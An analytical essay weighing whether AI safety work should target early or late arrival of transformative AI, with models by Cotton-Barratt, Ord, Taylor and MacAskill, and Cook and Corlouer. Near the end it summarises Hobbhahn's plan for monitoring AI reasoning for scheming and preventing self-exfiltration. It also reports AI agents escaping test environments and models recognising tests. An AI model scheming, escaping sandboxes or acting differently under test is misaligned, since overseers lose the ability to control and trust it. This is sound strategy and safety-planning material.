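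Other considerations favour starting soon. Course setting means working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction, and a correction does more good the earlier it comes. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, which are useful for longer if they come early. Growth creates more resources for later, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on might produce a hundred hours of other people's work. Some research also has serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

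Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended spending a decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing most of the direct research after that.

That advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. If human-level AI is only three years away, much of the advice no longer applies. The threat is close enough to study directly, new recruits will barely have finished training, and money invested at 3% a year will have grown by less than a tenth. Cotton-Barratt built on this point in 2015, arguing that only people working today can do anything about risks that come early, while many others will have a chance to work on risks that come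 late.

### Why effort is worth more where there is less of it

Cotton-Barratt's argument starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. The method comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which imagines that a problem has a threshold. Work below the threshold achieves nothing, and work that reaches it solves the problem completely. If we can't even guess the threshold's order of magnitude, a reasonable approximation is to spread our probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, from the lowest plausible difficulty $a$ to the highest, $b$. The chance that a total effort of $z$ is enough is then

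$$\frac{\ln(z/a)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

Suppose AI safety could take anywhere from 100 to a million researcher-years, and each doubling of effort within that range adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but takes a tenth as much work. More generally, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to $1/z$, where $z$ is the total work done by everyone before the deadline.

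Cotton-Barratt used this rule to compare AI that arrives within 20 years ($S$, for soon) with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ($L$, for later). Let $p$ be the probability of each case, $r$ the total resources it will receive if it happens, and $n$ the relevance of work done now, which is lower when nearsightedness is worse. The value of an extra unit of work on the early case, relative to the late one, is

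$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

The ratio of resources is inverted because an extra unit of work is less valuable when other people are doing more. The difficulty range $\ln(b/a)$ cancels out if it is the same in both cases. Even if the uncertainty covered six orders of magnitude in one case and three in the other, the answer would change only by a factor of two.

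He then asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates. Eight gave a figure for the probabilities, and there were five estimates of each of the other ratios.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total resources, late to early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
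| **Value of early work relative to late work** | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |

Using the median estimates, an extra unit of work on the early scenario does about three times as much good, even though that scenario is four to five times less likely.

This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so he also built a growth model that goes to the opposite extreme. In it, the total work on each problem grows exponentially because past work attracts new people. Someone who raises the total so far by 1% also raises the final total by 1%, whenever the deadline comes. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success in either case. But one unit is a bigger percentage of a small total, so its value is proportional to $1/h$, where $h$ is the work done so far:

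$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{h(L)}{h(S)}$$

The median estimate was that the late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, since the growth model unrealistically assumes that interest never levels off.

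### What the spread of estimates implies

The highest result for direct work is more than a thousand times the lowest. No researcher necessarily gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, so the extremes exaggerate how much the researchers disagreed. A fairer test keeps the median probability ratio and tries all 25 pairings of the estimates for the other two factors. The early case comes out ahead in 19 of them. Five of the six exceptions use the lowest estimate for resources, in which the late case receives only 1.4 times as much work as the early one.

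The main disagreement is therefore about how much more work the late case will eventually get. Cotton-Barratt thought work on the early and late cases was of broadly similar value, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. The models gave weak support for doing more work on the early case, but he noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the result.

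### Do the assumptions hold?

Cotton-Barratt warned that the models' results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the chance of success grew with the square root of effort instead, an extra unit of effort would be only about three times as valuable with a tenth of the resources. His median estimates would then give a ratio of 1.04, which is practically a tie.

The logarithmic rule can also fail completely. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a routine part certain to take 1,000 units of work, so any smaller total achieves nothing. If making AI safe required an equally long programme of experiments, and AI arrived so early that there was time for only 800 units, extra work on the early case would be wasted, however neglected it was.

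But AI safety probably doesn't have a single threshold. It seems more like the whole fields Cotton-Barratt also considered, which contain many problems. Researchers with little time could still find a better way to monitor AI agents, even if they had no hope of a complete theory of alignment. Extra work on the early case is therefore unlikely to be worthless, though its value may not grow logarithmically.

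The models also treat the two cases as separate problems, which Cotton-Barratt called unrealistic. Much research on today's AI systems would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2028 or 2038. This overlap could change the result of the growth model, in which a unit of early work is worth 0.66 units of late work. If early work also helped the late case more than about a third as much as work aimed directly at it, and late work did nothing for the early case, early work would be worth more.

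Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Ord's 2026 essay about timelines, thought that work for short timelines usually transfers well to longer ones, whereas work for long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes soon. Recruiting school pupils, for example, would do almost nothing if AI arrived in 2028. However, a new way of building AI could make research on today's models obsolete. Work for short timelines can also do lasting harm. A company that believes AI is imminent may join the race in the hope of making AI safer, and so speed up its arrival.

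### Are early scenarios still neglected?

When Cotton-Barratt was writing, almost nobody worked on AI safety. By rough counts, the field had about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Safety papers made up 0.3% of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019, and about 8% at the two that had announced 2026 results.

This growth has lowered the value of one more researcher on any timeline. It hasn't necessarily weakened the argument for early scenarios, which in the model depends on how much total work the early case receives relative to the late one. The number of people rose by about 40% a year between those counts. If that rate continued, the late case would receive far more work than the early one, but the gap would be much smaller if the field stopped growing.

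How people already divide their effort also matters. Ord thinks that governments, universities and civil society do far too little to prepare for early AI, but that people who specialise in making the transition go well already hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it, though he admits he can't see everything they do. One reader disagreed about the specialists. He wrote that they do a lot of research on problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon, and that too few of them try to delay its arrival.

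Both could be right if neglect varies by type of work. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* provides some support for this. It reports the views of 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk. Only 15% chose technical safety research as an area that most needed significantly more resources, placing it tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices. The organisers had invited people who already cared about these risks, and critics complained that the group represented a fairly narrow set of views. Even so, a technical researcher and a policy specialist may not add the same amount to preparations for an early arrival.

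### The model with 2026 probabilities

The survey and Ord's essay provide probabilities for a new version of the calculation. It is only an illustration, because the forecasts define advanced AI differently and the other inputs are assumptions. Suppose that early AI is three years away and late AI is twelve years away, which is close to Ord's median of 2038. Suppose also that past work equals three years of effort at the present rate, and that the relevance ratio is still 1.5.

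If annual effort stays constant, the early case receives six years' worth of work and the late case fifteen, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio rises to 6.4 if effort grows by 20% a year, and to 19 if it grows by 40%. The last three columns of the table show the value of an extra unit of work on the early case relative to the late one.

| Forecast from early 2026 | Chance of arrival by about 2030 | No growth in effort | 20% a year | 40% a year |
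|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Survey of safety leaders, median | 25% | 1.3 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 3.8 | 9.6 | 29 |

The early scenario comes out ahead nearly everywhere in the table, and the forecasts that followed METR's November report would put it further ahead. Even with Ord's fairly late forecast, it falls behind only if the field stops growing, and then only slightly.

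The growth model leads to a very different result. The 2015 estimate that late AI had received three times as much past work is probably out of date. If past work is now evenly divided, the value of early work relative to late work equals the ratio of the two probabilities. For Ord that ratio is 0.25, so work on the late case is four times as valuable. If specialists have in fact been prioritising early AI, work on the late case is more valuable still.

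The choice of model matters more now than it did in 2015. With Ord's probabilities and 20% growth, the two models' answers differ by a factor of almost ten, compared with five for the original medians. The direct model seems to suit a researcher testing safeguards on current systems, because that work doesn't mainly aim to attract other people. The growth model suits someone who recruits or teaches. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt's conclusion that work on late AI is useful mostly because it leads to more work later.

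### Does knowing more about the near future help?

Another common argument for working on early scenarios is that they are more predictable. Greenblatt adds that people may think more clearly about a situation that feels close and concrete.

The model's relevance ratio of 1.5 already includes most of this advantage, so anyone who accepts the result of 3.3 and then adds predictability as a further reason is counting it twice. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because knowing who will build the decisive system doesn't give anyone influence over them. If AI is a year away, company leaders and senior officials can still change a great deal, but most other people can't.

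In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought early scenarios would get too little attention because people fear looking foolish. Someone who spent 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance would very probably seem to have wasted that time. He thought this fear would outweigh people's preference for close, concrete problems, which might otherwise lead to too much work on early scenarios. The fear is probably weaker now that the heads of AI companies talk openly about short timelines, and the preference for close, concrete problems may matter more.

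### Is most of the danger in early arrival?

People who think that AI will probably turn out well have a particular reason to worry about early arrival. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 5% if it arrives later. Early arrival then accounts for six percentage points of risk and late arrival for four, so most of the risk comes from the less likely case.

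But planning should depend on how much of the danger people can remove. In a simple model, a given effort always lowers the odds of catastrophe by the same percentage. If the risk is $q$, a small effort reduces it by an amount proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is greatest when $q$ is 50% and shrinks towards zero as $q$ approaches 0% or 100%. In the example above, multiplying $q(1-q)$ by each scenario's probability gives 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042 for the early case and 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.038 for the late one, so the early case's clear lead almost disappears.

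Someone who considers early AI almost hopeless should reach the opposite conclusion and concentrate on the futures in which success is possible. If the risk were 95% with early arrival and 50% with late arrival, for example, effort would do about 21 times as much good in the late case. The argument from concentrated risk therefore works best for people who think early arrival is dangerous but survivable.

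Evidence that early arrival is riskier is limited. In the survey, people with shorter timelines tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The correlation also compares different people's overall views, so it doesn't show how much any of them thinks the risk depends on the date. Forethought expects takeover to be more likely on short timelines, but adds that the value of the future people would be saving also varies with the date.

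This argument also overlaps with neglectedness. One reason to expect more danger from early AI is that fewer people will have worked on making it safe. If so, a planner shouldn't count high risk and scarce effort as two independent reasons to favour the early case.

### Can people switch later?

People who prepare for AI to arrive early can change their plans if it arrives late, but those who prepare for a late arrival get no second chance if it comes early. Similarly, a student who wrongly believes that an essay is due this week loses much less than one who wrongly believes that it is due next month.

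A group of 500 safety researchers might think AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. If it hasn't arrived after 10 years, all of them will spend the second decade on the late case. To give each case the same total effort, they must spend the whole first decade on the early case, even though its probability is only 50%.

The logarithmic model gives the same answer. Let $p$ be the probability of early arrival. Let $R$ be the effort available in the second period relative to the first, and $k$ the number of units of later work that one unit of early preparation for the late case will produce. Ignoring work already done, the best share of today's effort to spend on the early case is

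$$p\left(1+\frac{R}{k}\right)$$

up to a maximum of 100%. If there is a 25% chance of early arrival, effort stays constant and preparation doesn't grow, so that $R$ and $k$ are both 1, the early case should get half of today's effort. If twice as much effort will be available in the second period, it should get three quarters.

The main objection is that some preparations for late AI can't wait. According to *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce...*, people should be working now on AI that arrives in 20 or 50 years, as well as on AI that arrives within 10. A treaty or a research field takes many years to develop, and adding people at the end can't fully make up for a late start. This makes $k$ larger in the formula. Ord guessed in 2014 that growth work might multiply tenfold. If early preparation does the same, the early case's share falls from 50% to 27.5%, barely above its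 probability.

People also can't always switch easily, because their skills, jobs and reputations may depend on the early scenario. Cotton-Barratt worried that if a large group of people seemed confident of early AI and the date passed, they would look silly and it would be harder to win attention for the late scenario, though he thought people could guard against this. Giving honest probabilities and keeping some slower projects going would partly help. In his August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord similarly recommended that governments prepare for early AI while also starting on treaties and institutions that may take many years to build.

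## When do longer timelines offer more leverage?

Cotton-Barratt uses models to compare how much a given effort raises the chance of success, and assumes that success is equally valuable whenever it comes. Taylor and MacAskill drop that assumption in their January 2026 Forethought note. A world that avoids AI takeover could still fall under a dictatorship or destroy itself in a war, and the chance of that may depend on when AI arrives.

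They describe two ways to improve the long-term future. Let $s$ be the chance of avoiding takeover and $v$ the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The future as a whole is then worth $s\times v$, and someone can try to raise either number:

$$\text{takeover impact}=\Delta s\times v\qquad\qquad\text{trajectory impact}=s\times\Delta v$$

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future is likely to go well without one, while preventing a coup or improving public debate is worth more if AI is unlikely to take over. An alignment researcher choosing between early and late scenarios therefore needs to estimate $v$ for each. Taylor and MacAskill think earlier discussions neglected $v$.

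### What would the saved future be worth?

To estimate $v$, they assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a near-best outcome, and that any of four problems would make such an outcome very unlikely. The first is extreme concentration of power, with fewer than 20 people controlling almost everything. The second is another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. The third is that too few of the people with power have values that would lead somewhere good after careful reflection. The fourth is that people with such values might still fail because they settle their views too early, fall for corrupting ideas or can't reach agreements with people who want something else.

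Each author guessed the chance of avoiding each problem, assuming the world had avoided takeover and the problems above it in the table. Multiplying the guesses gives $v$. The dates are for full automation of AI research.

| Chance of avoiding | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
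| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too few powerful people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, $v$** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On Taylor's figures, avoiding takeover is worth 0.27/0.21, or 1.29 times, as much in 2035 as in 2027. Someone trying to prevent takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% more in that case. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%. These thresholds assume both dates are equally likely. Someone who thought 2027 twice as likely as 2035 would favour 2027 even if they could reduce the risk equally in both.

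Taylor and MacAskill also both value 2035 well above 2045, by 93% and 58% respectively. Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14, and correcting this would reduce her 93% to about 75%. The error doesn't affect the comparison with 2027.

Taylor and MacAskill say that extreme concentration of power does most to lower the value of the 2027 future, while for the 2045 future it is the influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. MacAskill thinks America has a 95% chance of winning the race to AGI if it ends in 2027, but only 50% if it ends in 2045. Both think a tiny group is much more likely to end up with all the power if China wins.

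The row for concentration of power accounts for little of the result, though. Without it, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 would fall only from about 30% to 24% for Taylor and from about 55% to 45% for MacAskill. Most of the advantage comes from the last two rows of guesses, on good enough values and on reflection or bargaining. Concentrated power matters there too, since rule by 100 people would not meet the first row's definition but would still make good values at the top less likely. Taylor also worries that a rushed transition would lock in values that aren't quite right.

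These two rows are also the most speculative. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about the last row. Taylor's guesses for 2027 and 2035 differ by eight percentage points in one row and five in the other. Swapping them in both rows would put 2027 ahead by about 20%. The authors first expected the longest timelines to have the most valuable futures, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's prospects mattered. They think the point that $v$ needs to be estimated is more important than their estimates of it.

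The result also depends on treating anything short of a near-best future as almost worthless. If a future instead counts as a success when it avoids both dictatorship by a tiny group and the other catastrophes, only the first two rows matter, and the break-even falls to 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. The value of the future therefore gives little reason to prefer 2035 to someone who mainly wants humanity to survive in reasonable freedom.

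### Who should focus on which date?

Whether anyone can beat a break-even of 29% or 54% depends on what they can contribute. Forethought puts the growth of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI safety, at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. But other people's efforts would grow too, and if the risk is lower by then, there is less of it to remove.

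Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field can beat the break-even, because they can start work at once and have few competitors. They advise these people to focus on shorter timelines. They are less convinced that funders can beat it, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start organisations or train staff. A slower takeoff might also give funders a long period when they could hire as many copies of trustworthy, human-level AI researchers as they could afford. They therefore advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035.

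Some evidence suggests that people are scarcer than money. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that METR had about 30 promising projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that pace, METR would need roughly four to eight years to get through them all. Todd mentioned this as a reason to donate, but a donation in 2026 would help with a 2027 scenario only if METR could quickly find people to hire.

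Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future after takeover is avoided should focus on timelines of ten years or more, such as 2045. This is mainly because $s$ is probably higher then, so improvements are less likely to be wasted. They are unsure whether $\Delta v$ would be larger, because people would understand the problems better, but safety researchers would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI, especially if that was a government or a Chinese company.

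They give no figures for $s$, and the advantage could be small. If the chance of avoiding takeover was 70% in 2027 and 85% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 21% more in 2045. A researcher who expected to lose a fifth of their influence by then would have no reason to wait. The recommendation is stronger for people who think early takeover is very likely, and for those whose influence doesn't depend on contacts at today's leading companies.

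### How quickly should funders spend?

A funder who focuses on 2035 doesn't have to keep the money until then. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, models when a funder should spend. The funder in the model can invest money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. Research and influence both build up over time, with diminishing returns to spending more in any one year, and together they determine how prepared the world is.

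Let $p(t)$ be the probability density for AGI arriving at time $t$, and $Q(t)$ the chance that it goes well, given how prepared the world is by then. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

$$\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

where $d$ is a discount rate, mainly for the chance that some other disaster makes the work useless. $Q$ follows an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation does little when the world is hopelessly unready, a lot in the middle, and little again once success is nearly certain.

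The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, according to the model.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, below the model's optimal rate in all nine cases. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, because saved money may never be used, but if AGI is far away it is a reason to save until there is enough money to reach the point where extra spending helps most.

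Cook and Corlouer also compared the best spending schedule with a constant 4% a year. At medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better if the median arrival date for AGI was 2030 and 12% better if it was 2050. Poor timing therefore matters more when timelines are short. In the model, a funder that could spend a fifth of its money in a final year of clear warning before AGI would also do 56% better than one with no warning.

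The model supports spending early more strongly than the Forethought note does, partly because it leaves out $v$. Its discount rate of 2% a year makes success in 2035 worth about 15% less than success in 2027, whereas Taylor and MacAskill value the later success 29% or 54% more. Using their estimates would shift some spending later. But research paid for in 2026 can still be useful in 2035, so even a funder who accepted those estimates would have good reason to start now.

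The model's exact percentages deserve little trust, because it has around 40 adjustable inputs and Cook admits that he spent only about five minutes on some of them. The authors think its biggest weakness is that it poorly represents research funded by other people, which matters most on long timelines. It also assumes that money grows smoothly, but $17 billion of the $32.3 billion they attributed to effective altruism's donors belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. Donors who wait can therefore lose money they meant to spend later, even if AGI arrives late.

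### Planning for the whole distribution

These arguments don't settle which date to plan for, and in *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should pick one. He compares a minister who chooses the most convenient credible timeline to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. Waiting for experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible.

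Ord recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. Betting on early arrival would mean acting as though it were certain, and he thinks supporters of this approach overlook its drawbacks. Such a bet can lead people to compromise their principles to please whoever runs the leading companies or the government, though others may be in charge by 2035. It also makes some good projects look pointless. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord gave the example of a European or international alternative to American AI, which would be futile if AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten.

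Betting also puts credibility at risk. Ord writes that most people who hear a named year treat it as the moment they may start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects this to happen with *AI 2027*, because many news outlets reported its illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. Even the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and his colleagues leaves a 35–65% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually everything won't arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, people who gave only the year will look wrong and may find it harder to get a hearing in the 2030s. Giving the whole range would let them point out that they had allowed for this.

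Ord uses his own work to show how much value can be lost by ruling out slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within that time. Writing another book therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, though he once thought there was no time to write one. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it will still be their best option about half the time once they take AI timelines into account.

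Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, made the most direct challenge in a reply beneath the essay. He agreed that people should have broad probability distributions, but argued that most people, or at least most of the best-qualified, should still focus on short timelines. His reasons include the advantages of early work already discussed, but he also thinks riskier worlds usually offer more leverage, and he expects AI sooner than Ord does. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five.

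On Greenblatt's probabilities, a five-year project keeps only about half its value, so it has to be twice as good as the alternative, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's. If direct work now were also three times as valuable because it is neglected, the project would have to be six times as good on Greenblatt's probabilities and about four times as good on Ord's. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose 20–50% of its value, but says some are worth 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative, which would be enough in either case. How much the two should disagree in practice therefore depends on how common such projects are, and neither gives evidence about that.

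The counterargument Greenblatt finds most persuasive is close to Taylor and MacAskill's. His case for prioritising early scenarios would be weaker if much of the work should aim at a better future rather than at preventing takeover, and if work on a better future has more leverage on longer timelines. He doubted both points but was very uncertain. He has also written that building the community of people concerned with the long-term future deserves more effort, so his preference for early scenarios doesn't rule out all work that takes time to have an effect.

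### Careers and work that has to be done in order

Advice about timelines is more useful to individuals when it takes account of their position. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that a new graduate and a senior official should respond differently. The official can influence decisions this year, while the graduate may have far more influence in ten years and would give up much of it by abandoning all training.

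Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, makes a similar distinction between types of work. Policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and American government policy matters on almost any timeline. Policy work in China or in middle powers matters more on medium and long timelines, as do building skills and recruiting people.

Career growth is a reason to prioritise later scenarios only if someone's influence grows faster than the field. Suppose a researcher gets 20% more done each year, while the field keeps growing at its recent rate of about 40%. After eight years the researcher does about four times as much work, but the field is nearly 15 times as large. If the value of extra work falls in proportion to the total, as in Cotton-Barratt's direct model, a year of that researcher's work is worth less in 2035 than in 2027. But a student who goes from contributing almost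 nothing to running a research team could easily outpace the field.

Some work also has to happen in sequence. If a treaty needs ten stages that each take a year, it can't help in 2028, but it could be ready for 2038 if work starts soon. Forethought mentions candidates for state office, who may need several elections to reach an important national post, and a Chinese AI safety community, which would probably take a long time to build.

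Ord's example is arms control. The Cold War powers needed to prove to each other that they were destroying bombers, and eventually someone suggested sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. Ord told Wiblin that people find ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for a long time, and that many who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day on it.

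People who expect transformative AI to arrive late may still have reason to hurry, because the deadline for such work may be earlier. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* argues that a timeline should by default run to when people will make the most important decisions, rather than to some level of AI ability. If governments settle the main rules for AI in 2029, a policy career that peaks in 2036 could miss them even if transformative AI arrives in 2038.

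*Enough about AI timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a strong project shouldn't depend on small changes in the forecasts. That is fair for projects that would be useful on most timelines. If one project is ten times as good as another, a 29% or 54% difference in leverage shouldn't change the choice. But a large change in timelines can make a slow project nearly worthless.

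In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends that the community as a whole cover every plausible period while individuals specialise rather than hedge. In his view, those who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution shouldn't give it up just because AI might arrive first. If it does, they may feel foolish, but that wouldn't show their decision was wrong.

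### What if early arrival is almost hopeless?

Some people favour later scenarios because they think nobody could make AI safe in time if it came soon. Suppose a given effort always raises the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same small percentage. If the chance of success is 2% with early arrival and 50% with late arrival, the effort does about 13 times as much good in the late case, before allowing for how likely each case is. Trajectory work would also do less good if AI came early, because hardly any worlds would survive to benefit from it.

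Cook and Corlouer modelled when a funder who expects AGI soon should still save for worlds where it comes late. Saving was only occasionally the better choice in their model. The discount rate had to be low, and the chance of success had to be low but rise steeply at a level of preparation achievable within a few decades. Influence over AI developers also had to be either unimportant or unlikely to become much more expensive. They guessed that influence loses half its value in about three years without further spending, which makes it hard to store up for later.

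The argument also depends on confidence that early arrival is hopeless. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the chance of success is 2%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the problem is easier and the chance of success is 40%. The advantage of the late case then falls from 13-fold to about fourfold, and most of the value of early work comes from the possibility that the problem is easier than they expect. If they also thought early arrival was four times as likely as late arrival, the two cases would deserve about equal effort.

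If early arrival is much more dangerous than late arrival, delaying AI could be more valuable than preparing for either date. With success rates of 2% for early arrival and 50% for late, moving one percentage point of probability from early to late raises the overall chance of success by 0.48 points. If the chance of early arrival were 30%, safety research would have to raise the early success rate from 2% to 3.6% to do as much good. Cook and Corlouer left delay out of their model because they thought funders could do very little to postpone an early arrival. Companies did pause some training in 2026, but only for days or weeks, which is too short to turn an early arrival into a late one.

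## What plans have been made for short timelines?

Some plans for short timelines accept that time is short and focus on what companies can do within months, such as guarding and monitoring their own models better. Others try to gain more time, usually through an agreement between America and China.

### Working to the deadline

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) imagines advising an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow his plan if it causes no more than three months' delay. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He was worried that so few detailed plans were public and invited people to improve on his.

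He assumed that nobody would stop racing, that safety research would produce no breakthroughs, and that there would be no major treaty or American law. Even then, he thought a company had to achieve at least two things, the first of which was security. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company must be able to stop spies from stealing the model's weights and stop the model from copying itself to outside computers. He asked for at least level four on the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale, which is roughly enough to stop most hacking operations by a leading state.

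The second requirement is that the first AI to greatly speed up research, say tenfold, is not scheming successfully. An AI schemes successfully if it hides aims of its own and isn't caught. If the company meets both requirements, it can use this AI to do perhaps a century's worth of safety research in less than a year, and so make the next system safer.

Hobbhahn sorted his measures into two layers, the first of which he considered essential. Companies should keep their models reasoning in readable language that reflects why they act, even if ordinary use then costs twice as much and high-stakes use five times as much. Small, cheap models should read that reasoning constantly and flag signs of scheming, especially when AI agents are working inside the company. Companies also need ways to limit the harm an untrusted model could do, in case its reasoning stops being readable. The rest of the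 layer is better tests, strong security and research into when and why models scheme.

The second layer includes better alignment training, more openness about safety plans and a stronger safety culture. It also includes basic research into how models work, but Hobbhahn thought it was too risky to rely on settling the fundamentals first. He suggested researchers might do better to write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out later than to run so many experiments themselves.

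The deadline also forced him to lower his standards. He thought companies probably couldn't reach RAND's highest security level within two or three years, or build the kind of safety culture he wanted, which he said existed only in militaries, if anywhere. So he picked out the most important part of that culture, which is for a company's leaders to agree beforehand on what evidence would make them stop, and then look for it. Some security measures take years to develop, so companies have to start on them well before they seem necessary.

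Hobbhahn admitted that the plan was inconsistent in places. A company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay more for readable reasoning. One commenter objected to his tone, arguing that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first such AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn conceded that leaving out one measure wouldn't necessarily lead to catastrophe, but said he meant that the risk would be far higher than humanity should accept.

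Another commenter pointed out that the plan leaves governments out. He wanted an alternative in which people prepare to brief senior officials, help governments to spot emergencies, and work out how to verify an agreement before anyone asks for one. It would also cover what the other companies should do if one takes an insurmountable lead. He argued that American policy can change abruptly, as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write that plan in detail.

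### How Hobbhahn's assumptions have fared

His forecast of AI's abilities was fairly good. He expected AI to do eight-hour machine-learning tasks reliably in 2026. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, though a 50% success rate isn't reliable. He also expected AI to occasionally produce research worthy of a top conference, but the two attempts that Kirgis and colleagues studied fell short of that standard.

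Readable reasoning has given less protection than the plan requires. Investigators used it to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack afterwards, but nobody used it to stop the attack. Hobbhahn also relies on tests, which look less trustworthy now that models can often tell when they are being tested.

Security may be the requirement furthest from being met. A commenter on the plan inferred from Google's safety framework that the company was below RAND's third security level. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly escaped test environments, though none is known to have stolen its own weights. Hobbhahn was too pessimistic about legislation, but the new American and European rules are still too limited to replace much of the work his plan assigns to companies.

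### Making the timeline longer

Hobbhahn took the race as given. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, released a plan for ending it. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't expect it by default. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Lawfare that 2030 was the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo himself expected superintelligence sooner.

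In the scenario, candidates in America's 2028 presidential election argue over five options.

| Option | What America does | How much it slows AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D | Races as fast as possible, which is the default | Not at all |
| Plan C | Slows down slightly for safety while staying ahead of China | By a few months at most |
| Plan B | Does the same, and holds China back with anything from export controls to sabotage or military strikes | Somewhat more |
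| Plan A | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and openly | By about ten years |
| Plan S | Agrees with China to shut advanced AI development down | Most |

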